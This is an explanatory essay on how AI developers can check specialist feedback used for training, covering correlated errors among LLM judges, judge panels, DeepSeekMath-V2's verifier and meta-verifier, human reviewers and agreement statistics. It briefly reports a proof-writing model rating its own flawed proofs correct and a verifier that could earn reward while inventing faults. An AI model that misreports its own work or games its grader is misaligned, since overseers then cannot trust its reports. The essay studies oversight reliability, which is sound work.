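| The model in training | 300 | 0% | 0 |

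A separate judge is better than the model itself, which would throw away every correction. But a judge that is right on 80% of pairs overall may be right on little more than half of the pairs that matter most. Independence alone is not enough either. If a specialist is right 90% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, the specialist would be right in 69% of their disagreements.

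The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues, who measured them by reading verdicts from the internal activity of 15 openly available models. Pairs of models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, had an average correlation of 0.36, and pairs from different families 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%), and with a second way of reading the verdicts it was slightly higher. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The maker's name is therefore a poor guide to how often two models accept the same false claims, and a developer would do better to measure this on questions with known answers.

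Other research finds that the overlap is widespread. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would raise the figure even for unrelated models. But one pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong option almost every time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

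Kim and colleagues also had models judge one another. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, marking their right answers wrong where its own were mistaken. Underrating is the more serious problem for expert feedback, since the specialist is supposed to know more than the judge.

A judge also favours models that resemble it in other ways. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine judges, models got higher marks when their mistakes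 were more like the judge's, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found this too. A developer therefore faces a trade-off, because the judges most likely to know the field are also the most likely to share another strong model's remaining mistakes. Goel and colleagues do not know why mistakes grow more similar, though they found that harder questions explain little of it.

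Recent models from different companies also often make the same grading mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alongside Jev, a model of a different design that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The other three judges repeated 96% of the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, compared with about 50% expected if their mistakes were independent. The same companies' higher-priced models repeated 95%.

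Some of these verdicts may not be mistakes. Most of the confident errors on items that several people had rated were on items where the raters had disagreed, as the three psychiatrists did. The judges may have all given a defensible answer that was hidden by averaging the human ratings. For a developer who wants an independent check, though, a shared answer is nearly as unhelpful when it is defensible as when it is wrong.

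### Why a panel of judges adds little

If one judge might share the model's mistakes, the developer could consult nine and take a majority vote. The value of the extra votes depends on how correlated they are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics, in which k judges with an average error correlation of φ are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

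independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on. The panel beat its best member by only 0.2 points on one dataset and lost to it on two others. Many of the sentences were ambiguous even to people, which lowers all these scores, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

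Models also fail on the same questions in mathematics, where there is less ambiguity. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 330 competition problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17. No vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems. The true number may be lower, because an error in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail.

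Human experts may be more independent of one another than models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those forecasters came from large crowds, however, and the errors of twelve specialists who trained in the same few clinics would probably be more correlated.

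Some errors that models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. As many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and at least 11% could be proven false from such contradictions.

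A developer could similarly ask two judges whether A is better than B and then, separately, whether B is better than A. This would catch judges that tend to say yes, but not two judges that had both learned the specialist's outdated rule, since they would prefer the wrong answer whichever way the developer asked.

### A field test on 45,000 peer reviews

A judge that knows little about a subject can still spot some faults in an expert's feedback, such as vagueness, rudeness, or a question that the text under review already answers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested a model on such faults in the largest experiment so far. It took place at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2025, a leading AI conference, where referees wrote nearly 45,000 reports on submitted papers.

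The researchers chose about half of the reports at random. An hour after a referee submitted one of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read it along with the paper. Two copies of the model drafted suggestions, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed errors and trivial complaints, and a fifth formatted the result. If the suggestions then passed four automatic tests, the system sent them privately to the referee, who could ignore them. Each report took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

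Referees revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reports that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of reports in the control group. One referee had asked how a method performed on Llama. After receiving feedback from the system that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, the referee changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Authors also wrote 6% longer replies when a referee had been in the group chosen for feedback. Because that group was chosen at random, these differences are good evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote.

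The evidence that the reports improved is weaker. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that referees adopted 12,222 suggestions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the suggestions, also decided which ones they had adopted. Two AI researchers compared 100 reports before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but all 100 came from referees who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions. Revised reports also grew by 80 words on average, and the paper cites earlier work in which people judging peer reviews were biased by length.

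None of these measures shows whether the referees' criticisms were correct. A referee who had misread a proof could follow every suggestion and still repeat the mistake in a longer, clearer and more polite review. The system was meant to point out misunderstandings, but it rarely did, because the researchers required it to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the referee wrong. Neither the average change in referees' scores nor the papers' acceptance rates differed significantly between the two groups.

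The developer in the rare disease example could expect similar help. A judge could send a comment like "B is worse" back to the specialist for a reason, which would make the feedback more useful for training and might discourage guessing. But this would not fix a specific, well-written reason that is ten years out of date.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to check its checker

When a model checks whether a grader's criticisms are correct, it adds another link to the grading regress. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built for mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. A computer can mechanically check a proof written in a formal language, but a person or model has to read a prose proof to judge it.

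They began with expert judgements. The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic but minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The team then trained a second model, the verifier, to read a proof, list its faults and give it a score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier's reward was

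$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that the analysis was in the required format. A verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof the expert had scored 0 would earn half the reward.

This reward doesn't depend on the faults the verifier lists. If a proof deserves a 0, the verifier earns full reward for giving it a 0, even if the verifier overlooks the real flaw and invents another. Feedback from specialists has the same weakness when a developer collects only their choices, because a specialist can choose the better answer for a bad reason.

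The team therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses too. They asked whether the faults it described really existed and whether those faults justified the score. From these ratings the team trained a meta-verifier, a model that reads a problem, a proof and an analysis and rates the analysis. The verifier's new reward multiplied three numbers together:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

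Because the terms of the reward are multiplied, an invented fault can cancel all of it. A verifier that gives exactly the right score still gets no reward if the meta-verifier rates its analysis 0.

On proofs the team had set aside for testing, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores remained as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it, so the average would probably have risen even if the analyses had not improved. The meta-verifier was trained on mathematicians' ratings, so the rise is some evidence of improvement, but new ratings from mathematicians would have been much better evidence.

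The verifier then supplied rewards for training the model that writes proofs. When the team had that model write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They retrained it to assess its own work honestly, with 76% of its reward coming from the proof and 24% from the accuracy and quality of its self-assessment.

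As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, and the team moved towards automatic labels. The verifier wrote several analyses of each new proof. If an analysis reported a fault, the model checked that analysis several times and counted it as valid if most of the checks confirmed it. The proof received the lowest score any analysis gave it, provided that enough of the analyses giving that score were valid. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof received a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human labels, and Shao and colleagues report that they agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks.

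Mathematicians also marked the finished system's proofs for recent competitions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, when the best human score was 90. Experts marked its answers to another 60 olympiad-style problems. The proofs the mathematicians accepted as complete had passed all 64 of the verifier's attempts to find a fault. Other results in the paper, including a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, use the verifier's own scores.

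The competition results are strong evidence that a system trained this way can work in mathematics, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

### When a second level helps

A second level of checking can help because confirming a fault is often easier than finding one. A reader looking for an error in a four-page proof has to examine every step, but if someone claims that line 12 divides by zero, the reader only has to check that line.

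Suppose a verifier writes eight analyses of each proof, and each analysis has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof and a 10% chance of inventing one in a good proof. If one reported flaw is enough to fail a proof, the verifier fails 94% of the bad proofs but also 57% of the good ones. If a meta-verifier then checks each reported flaw, confirming 90% of the real ones and 10% of the invented ones, the system still fails 92% of the bad proofs but only 8% of the good ones.

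This calculation assumes that every attempt has a fresh chance of finding the flaw. If the verifier cannot recognise a kind of flaw, eight hundred attempts will find nothing, and the rule will give the proof a perfect score. The meta-verifier cannot catch the flaw either, because it only examines faults that the verifier has reported. DeepSeek also trained a single model to do both jobs, so the two levels probably share some blind spots.

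Confirming a fault is also not always easier than finding it. A proof contains most of what a reader needs to check it, but a specialist's criticism may not. If a specialist writes that patients with one presentation of the disease cannot tolerate a certain drug, a judge can find the sentence about the drug immediately but still has to know whether those patients can tolerate it. The developer can make this easier by asking specialists to cite a guideline or paper for each fault, but that works only for published knowledge. And where competent people disagree about what counts as a fault, as the psychiatrists did, someone would have to decide whose view the second level should enforce.

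DeepSeek's chain of checkers depends on trusted human judgements at both levels, because mathematicians scored the proofs and then scored the analyses of those proofs. The twelve specialists would likewise have to judge answers, and then a model's critiques of answers, before the system could save them any time.

An earlier method used no experts at either level. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu et al., 2024) extended the self-rewarding approach by having one small Llama 3 model write answers, grade them, and then choose the better of its own gradings. Training on its comparisons of both answers and gradings raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model picks the winners, from 22.9% to 39.4%. So a model can become a better judge, at least by another model's standards, by choosing among its own judgements. But because the same model works at every level, if it has learned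 the outdated rule about the rare disease, it will write answers that follow the rule, give them high marks, and prefer the gradings that did so.

### People who see the model's verdict first

Many developers keep people involved by showing specialists the model's verdict and asking them to correct it, which is quicker than having them judge from scratch. DeepSeek similarly gave its human annotators the verifier's analyses to help them find faults, before it automated its labels.

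People who see the model's verdict may simply adopt it. Dietz and colleagues (2025) call this the rubber-stamp effect in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a paper on using language models to evaluate search engines and similar systems. The effect makes the grading circular again, because a label that appears to come from a person may really be the model's. A developer who then tests the model against these labels will find high agreement, partly because the model helped produce them.

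Suppose a specialist is right on 90% of pairs and the model in training is right on 70%. If she sees the model's choices, accepts them without thought on half the pairs, and judges the other half independently, her accuracy falls to 80%. Her agreement with the model rises from 66% to 83%. The developer sees only the agreement and may take the rise as a sign that the model has improved.

Experienced professionals do anchor on such verdicts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

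The ICLR experiment used a safer order. Referees wrote a full report and scored the paper before they saw any suggestions, and the suggestions did not propose a score. That may be one reason average scores changed no more than in the control group. The developer could also have each specialist record a choice before seeing the model's, and keep both that choice and any revision. The first choices would be free of the model's influence, and the revisions would show how often specialists change their minds and whether they move towards the model. But each specialist would still spend the full hour on every pair, so showing her the model's verdict would no longer save time.

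## Human reviewers who grade other experts

A developer who doesn't trust a model to grade the specialists can pay people to do it. Whether this improves the labels depends on how accurate the reviewers are and what happens when a reviewer disagrees with a specialist.

### What another opinion is worth

In the simplest arrangement, a reviewer judges each pair and changes the label if she disagrees with it. The final label is always her own choice, so the labels end up as accurate as she is. Suppose the specialists label 90% of pairs correctly, and the reviewer is a general physician who picks the better answer on 75% of pairs and whose mistakes are independent of theirs. Out of 1,000 pairs, she corrects 75 of the specialists' mistakes and overturns 225 of their correct labels. The developer pays for a second judgement on every pair, and accuracy falls from 90% to 75%.

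A reviewer who is as good as the specialists corrects 90 mistakes and introduces 90 new ones, so her work adds nothing either.

The labels do improve if a disagreement leads to a further opinion instead of an automatic correction. Two specialists judge each pair without seeing each other's choice, and a third judges only the pairs on which they differ. The two are both right on 81% of pairs and both wrong on 1%. On the other 18%, the third specialist is right nine times out of ten:

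$$0.9^2 + (2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) \times 0.9 = 0.972$$

The final accuracy is 97.2%, with an average of 2.18 gradings per pair. For 1,000 pairs at an hour per grading, each specialist would spend about 182 hours instead of 83.

This gain comes from the independence of the three opinions and doesn't require a senior grader. If a leading expert who is right on 95% of pairs overrules everyone else, accuracy is 95%, which is less than three ordinary specialists achieve. Even the general physician is useful, as long as she cannot overrule anyone. When she disagrees with a specialist, the developer can send the pair to a second specialist, which gives 94.5% accuracy with only 1.3 specialist gradings per pair on average.

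| Arrangement | Final accuracy | Specialist gradings per pair |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist, no review | 90% | 1 |
| Generalist (75%) overrules the specialist | 75% | 1 |
| Second specialist overrules the first | 90% | 2 |
| Leading expert (95%) overrules the specialist | 95% | 2 |
| Generalist flags disagreements, second specialist decides them | 94.5% | 1.30 |
| Two specialists, third decides disagreements | 97.2% | 2.18 |

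All these figures depend on accuracies that the developer doesn't know. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* similarly criticizes academic journals for assuming that two referees are more reliable than one while rarely measuring how reliable either is. If the specialists are right less than half the time on some kind of question, adding opinions makes the result less accurate. When each specialist is right 40% of the time, the three-person arrangement is right only 35% of the time.

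### Twelve people who trained together

The specialists' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all twelve get the same 5% of pairs wrong because they learned from the same teachers, and each gets another 5% wrong independently, so each is still right on 90% of pairs. If a third specialist decides disagreements, accuracy reaches only 94.2%. About 58 of every 1,000 labels are still wrong, and 50 of those are on pairs that all twelve get wrong. Asking more of the twelve specialists about each pair could never raise accuracy above 95%.

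The developer would see no warning of this, because shared mistakes increase agreement and make worse labels look more trustworthy. Two specialists agree on 82% of pairs if their mistakes are independent, but on 91% if they share half their mistakes.

Reviewers are also less independent if they approve the labels they are checking without thinking, as people do with a model's judgments. If the second specialist accepts the first one's choice this way on half the pairs, accuracy falls from 97.2% to 93.6%. The developer can prevent this by hiding the first label, but hiding who wrote a critique is harder. In a field of twelve people, a reviewer may recognise a colleague's phrasing or favourite references, and may grade leniently if she knows that colleague will referee her next grant application.

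### How an outsider can judge an expert

The developer's own staff are in a weaker position than any of these reviewers because they can't judge the answers at all. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguishes this position from that of experts who grade one another. An expert can compare a colleague's opinions with her own, although a specialist who believes the outdated rule will then mark down a colleague who knows the newer one. A novice has no opinions of his own to compare, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence he could use to choose between two experts who disagree.

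A novice can compare the arguments that rival experts give. He usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support her conclusion, but he can notice that she answers every objection while her rival leaves objections unanswered, and infer that she probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, and he warns that quick, smooth replies may only show that someone is a practised debater. A developer could have two specialists exchange written reasons about a disputed pair and let an engineer read the exchange. This might expose a specialist who has no reasons, but it would be less likely to expose one whose reasons are fluent and out of date. A specialist can also now get fluent reasons from a language model.

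A novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman shows with probability theory when this is worth doing. If one specialist, X, has said that answer A is better, the extra weight of a second specialist, Y, saying the same is

$$\frac{P(\text{Y picks A} \mid \text{X picks A and A is better})}{P(\text{Y picks A} \mid \text{X picks A and A is worse})}$$

If Y makes independent mistakes and is right 90% of the time, this ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9, so Y's agreement multiplies the odds that A is better by nine. If Y always copies X, the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence, no matter how many reviewers copy X. In the cases above, the ratio is about 1.8 when the specialists share half their mistakes and about 1.7 when Y copies X on half the pairs.

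In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general principle, arguing that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can be informative in one way, since a novice who doesn't know how good X is may learn something from well-informed people's choice to follow her. That is a reason to trust X somewhat more, but the developer still has only one opinion about the pair.

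Appraisals by other experts, including degrees and professional certificates, help keep impostors out, but they don't help choose among twelve specialists who hold the same certificates. Some of those specialists may have trained and certified the others.

Evidence about an expert's interests is easier for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The developer can ask each specialist to name her research funders. This would be less useful if one company made the only treatment for the disease and had funded all twelve specialists. Goldman notes that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect, because the people he would ask about it have it too.

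Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. A novice who repeatedly sees an expert make such predictions correctly can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that she knows something he doesn't. Once he has verified a few experts, he can also give some credit to the people they trained or recommend.

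The most valuable evidence about the twelve specialists is a record of how often their predictions prove correct, and it is scarce. When a specialist predicts the result of a genetic test, an engineer can soon check whether she was right and record it. But many of her judgments concern long-term treatment and can't be checked as quickly. Giving credit to her trainees also carries a risk, because they may have learned her mistakes along with her knowledge.

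### Can people tell a good review from a bad one?

Journals and conferences would like to reward good referees, so scientists have tested how well experts grade other experts. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, which took place in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers recruited 7,740 volunteers, who included paper authors, referees, and the meta-reviewers who oversee referees. The volunteers completed 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 referee reports on submitted papers, and each evaluation gave the report an overall score from 1 to 7.

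The study included a randomised trial of whether people score longer reports higher. The researchers padded ten reports from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating headings, copying the summary into other sections and pasting in the paper's abstract, taking care to add nothing useful. They then showed either an original or a padded version to 458 people who had not seen the reports before. The padded reports scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Meta-reviewers also preferred the padded versions, by a slightly smaller margin. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that length alone raises a score.

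A specialist whose bonus depends on ratings like these has a reason to write longer critiques, whether or not she has more to say.

Authors also favoured reports that recommended accepting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of reports on the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection, that were similar in length and that other people had rated about equally. The paper's author scored the favourable report 1.4 points higher on average, although the scores had no effect on whether the conference accepted the paper. If a developer asked specialists to rate the reviewers who check their work, a reviewer could similarly earn good ratings by approving everything.

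The evaluators also disagreed with one another about as much as referees disagree about papers. When two evaluators had rated the same two reports, they ranked them in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the question. This excludes ties, and random scores would give 50%. At an earlier NeurIPS, referees ranked pairs of papers in opposite orders 25% to 30% of the time.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that splits each score into the quality of the report, the harshness of the evaluator and noise. By its estimates, quality accounts for only about a third of the variation in single scores. If three people rate each report, quality accounts for about 60% of the variation in the averages. These figures overstate the role of quality, because the model counts as quality anything that evaluators consistently like, including padding if they like it. The volunteers knew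 they were in an experiment and had nothing at stake. People might take more care if their ratings had consequences, but they would also have more reason to favour their friends.

Agreement among evaluators can't show whether they reward the right things. Checking that requires knowing what a good review should have found. Michael Callaham and colleagues ran such a check at a medical journal where editors scored every review from 1 to 5. Their study, published in 1998, covered 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers over three and a half years. The researchers also sent 124 of the reviewers a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Reviewers with high average scores reported twice as many of the flaws as those with low scores, and the correlation between average score and flaws reported was 0.53.

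This is the best evidence here that people can recognise a good expert, and the editors did so without knowing who would do well on the test. But they needed an average over several reviews, because only a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between reviewers. The study also found that you couldn't reliably tell how many flaws a reviewer could find from how often her recommendation matched the journal's decision. A developer who grades specialists by how often their labels match the final label may be using a similarly poor measure.

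Later research has not settled how best to grade reviews. *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation* describes the agreement between editors in earlier studies as modest, and attributes some of the disagreement to the editors' experiences and priorities. People can value different things in a critique, as the three psychiatrists did in a response to a patient.

### How data companies check their contractors

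Companies that supply feedback to AI developers already use people to review other people's work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, reports that some projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. The article draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors working on OpenAI's models.

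Part of the reviewers' job is to catch contractors who use AI. One document forbids reviewers to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, and bans AI detection tools because they are unreliable. Reviewers must look for signs such as repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work, and "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They must not tell a contractor why they suspect him, since that would help him hide his AI use. Two of the contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used it.

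The ban is sensible because a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's opinion turns human feedback back into a model's judgement of its own work. But the listed signs concern style and speed, so they can flag a careful specialist who writes like a chatbot and miss a careless one who puts a wrong opinion in her own words. If the task is only to choose between two answers, there is no writing to inspect.

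Another contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either pick answers at random without paying attention or deliberately pick the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. It would matter more among the twelve specialists. If one of them chose at random, the share of correct labels would fall from 90% to about 87%, and if she always chose the answer she thought worse, it would fall to 83%.

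A second opinion is good at exposing random or deliberately wrong choices. Two honest specialists whose mistakes are independent disagree on 18% of pairs. A specialist who chose at random would disagree with an honest colleague on 50%, and a saboteur who always chose the worse answer would disagree on 82%. A few dozen shared pairs would usually be enough to identify the saboteur.

Workers' accounts suggest that the system for checking their work can lower its quality. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. The complaints it lists include unclear evaluation metrics. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately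 trained. A union campaigning for better conditions collected this testimony from workers with a median wage of $15 an hour, and specialist physicians may have quite different experiences. Still, a time limit can make a good reviewer perform poorly. A specialist who needs an hour to judge a pair but gets ten minutes may be no more accurate than the general physician, and if the developer lets her overrule her colleagues, she will make their labels worse.

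### Guards who watch one another

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed the regress of checkers in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that setting guards over an unfaithful wife was useless because nobody could trust the guards.

Hurwicz thought Juvenal too gloomy and described several ways a chain of guards can end. It can end with people who behave honestly without being watched and have the power to discipline others. He called them intervenors and gave certain judges as an example. It can also end with voters, who can remove officials who tolerate corruption, or with officials who are ambitious. In one agency he described, staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors until higher officials set up a sting operation, which also advanced those officials' careers.

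Hurwicz also imagined guards watching each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so no fourth guard is needed. The twelve specialists could form a similar circle, each reviewing a sample of the next one's work. But Hurwicz said the circle works on the condition that watching people makes them truthful, and whether it does is much of what the developer wants to know. The circle could also fail through collusion, for example if the three guards agreed to split the treasure.

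The lecture is about honesty, and honest people can still be wrong. Having specialists grade one another in a circle can discourage guessing, but it can't give them knowledge that none of them has. If twelve conscientious specialists all believed the outdated rule, they would approve one another's labels.

### A tree with one trusted grader

Computer scientists have worked out a more exact way to end the chain of reviewers, for university classes in which students grade one another's homework. Such classes usually gave students credit for grades close to the class average. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a class of 83 students in which more and more students gave full marks to everything. By the thirteenth assignment, 60% were doing so. They avoided the work of grading and agreed with one another perfectly, while the few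 who graded carefully lost credit for disagreeing.

One remedy is for the instructor to grade some of the homework too and penalise students whose grades differ from hers. In classes that used this option, 11.3% of students gave full marks to everything, compared with 24.3% before the option existed. Instructors chose whether to use it, so other differences between the classes may explain some of the drop. The instructor's workload also grows with class size. In one worked example, she has to grade at least 13 pieces of homework for a class of 100 students, and would have to grade roughly ten times as many for a class of 1,000.

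To avoid this, de Alfaro and colleagues arrange the graders in a tree with the instructor at the top. Each person regrades one item graded by each person directly below and scores that person by how close the two grades are. Nobody knows which of their items the person above will check. The instructor grades truthfully by assumption, so the students just below her do best by grading truthfully. The students below them then also face truthful graders, and the same reasoning applies to every layer down to the bottom. The instructor checks only the top layer of students, so her work stays the same however large the class becomes.

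The developer could arrange the twelve specialists in a small tree if it had one more person whose judgement it trusted. She would check three specialists, each of whom would check three others. In each round, the nine specialists at the bottom would judge three pairs each, or 27 in all. The three above them would regrade nine of these pairs, and the trusted person would regrade three of the nine. For 1,000 pairs, she would make about 111 judgements, compared with 333 if she checked a third of every specialist's work herself.

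Truthful grading takes effort, so the penalty for a bad grade has to outweigh the time saved by guessing. If K is the number of people each grader checks, H is the cost of grading honestly, D is the cost of not bothering and P is the penalty, de Alfaro and colleagues show that people will grade honestly if

$$P > K(H - D)$$

In the specialists' tree, K is 3 and guessing saves an hour, so the penalty would have to exceed three hours' pay if checks always exposed guessers and never penalised honest graders. But careful specialists with independent mistakes disagree on 18% of pairs, and a guesser disagrees with a careful specialist on only 50%. Because the gap between these rates is so small, the penalty for each disagreement has to exceed nine hours' pay. A careful specialist in the bottom layer would then lose an average of 34 minutes' pay on each pair, which takes her an hour to judge, and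 the developer would have to raise her basic pay to make up for it.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that the reasoning behind the tree requires every grader to know which layer she is in. They also show that rewarding graders simply for matching their peers lets them agree on something easy to see, such as an essay's length. In the tree, each grader has to match someone above her who has a reason to be accurate, which makes this shortcut less attractive.

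Graders, though, want to match the verdict of the person above them, even when that verdict is wrong. Suppose one of the three upper specialists believes the outdated rule. The specialists below him who know better will lose pay whenever he checks a pair with that presentation of the disease, so they do best to copy his mistake. The trusted person would regrade about 37 of his pairs, of which around four would have that presentation. If she knows the newer rule, four mistakes of the same kind should be enough for her to notice his error. If she doesn't, the penalties will push all twelve specialists towards the outdated rule.

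The tree therefore lets a small amount of trusted judgement check the work of many experts, but someone still has to provide that judgement. With only twelve people qualified, the developer would have to promote one of them to reviewer without checking their judgement, or find pairs whose right answers it can learn in some other way.

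## What agreement between experts shows

A developer without a trusted reviewer can give the same pairs to two specialists and count how often they choose the same answer. The developer doesn't need an answer key or any knowledge of the disease. High agreement suggests that another specialist would have given similar labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are right.

### Percentages, kappa and alpha

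The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. This share includes agreement by luck. Two specialists who toss coins agree half the time, and two who each call a random 95% of answers safe agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for luck. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

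$$\kappa = \frac{p_0 - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is calculated by multiplying the shares of items that the two graders put in each category, then adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance, and negative for agreement below that level.

Suppose two specialists each mark the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe for patients, and agree on 90 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

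| | Balanced verdicts | Verdicts 95% "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 45 | 90 |
| Both say unsafe | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the second case, each specialist marks five answers as unsafe, but they never pick the same one. A developer who wants to find dangerous answers has learned almost nothing, despite the 90% agreement. The low kappa doesn't prove that the specialists are careless, because the sample may contain too few unsafe answers to test them. In that case, the developer would need to add more.

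Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For these two cases it gives almost the same values as kappa. Alpha also works with any number of graders, even if some skip items, so it would suit twelve specialists who each judge a different selection of pairs. For ratings on a scale, a common version squares the gap between two ratings, so a gap between one and five counts sixteen times as much as a gap between four and five.

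Alpha also falls when one verdict is rare. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied two programs that pick out the snippets of a legal case behind a model's prediction of whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Legal experts marked whether each snippet supported finding a violation. They accepted 13 of the first program's 159 snippets, with an alpha of 0.73, and 8 of the second's 170, with an alpha of 0.53. If individual experts accepted snippets about as rarely as the majority did, any two of them agreed roughly 96% of the time for both programs. The second alpha is lower mainly because accepted snippets were rarer.

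### Fifty shared pairs are not enough

Suppose two specialists judge the same 50 pairs and agree on 40. If each answer is equally likely to be the better one, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. The usual 95% confidence interval is

$$0.6 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/50}}{1-0.5} = 0.6 \pm 0.22$$

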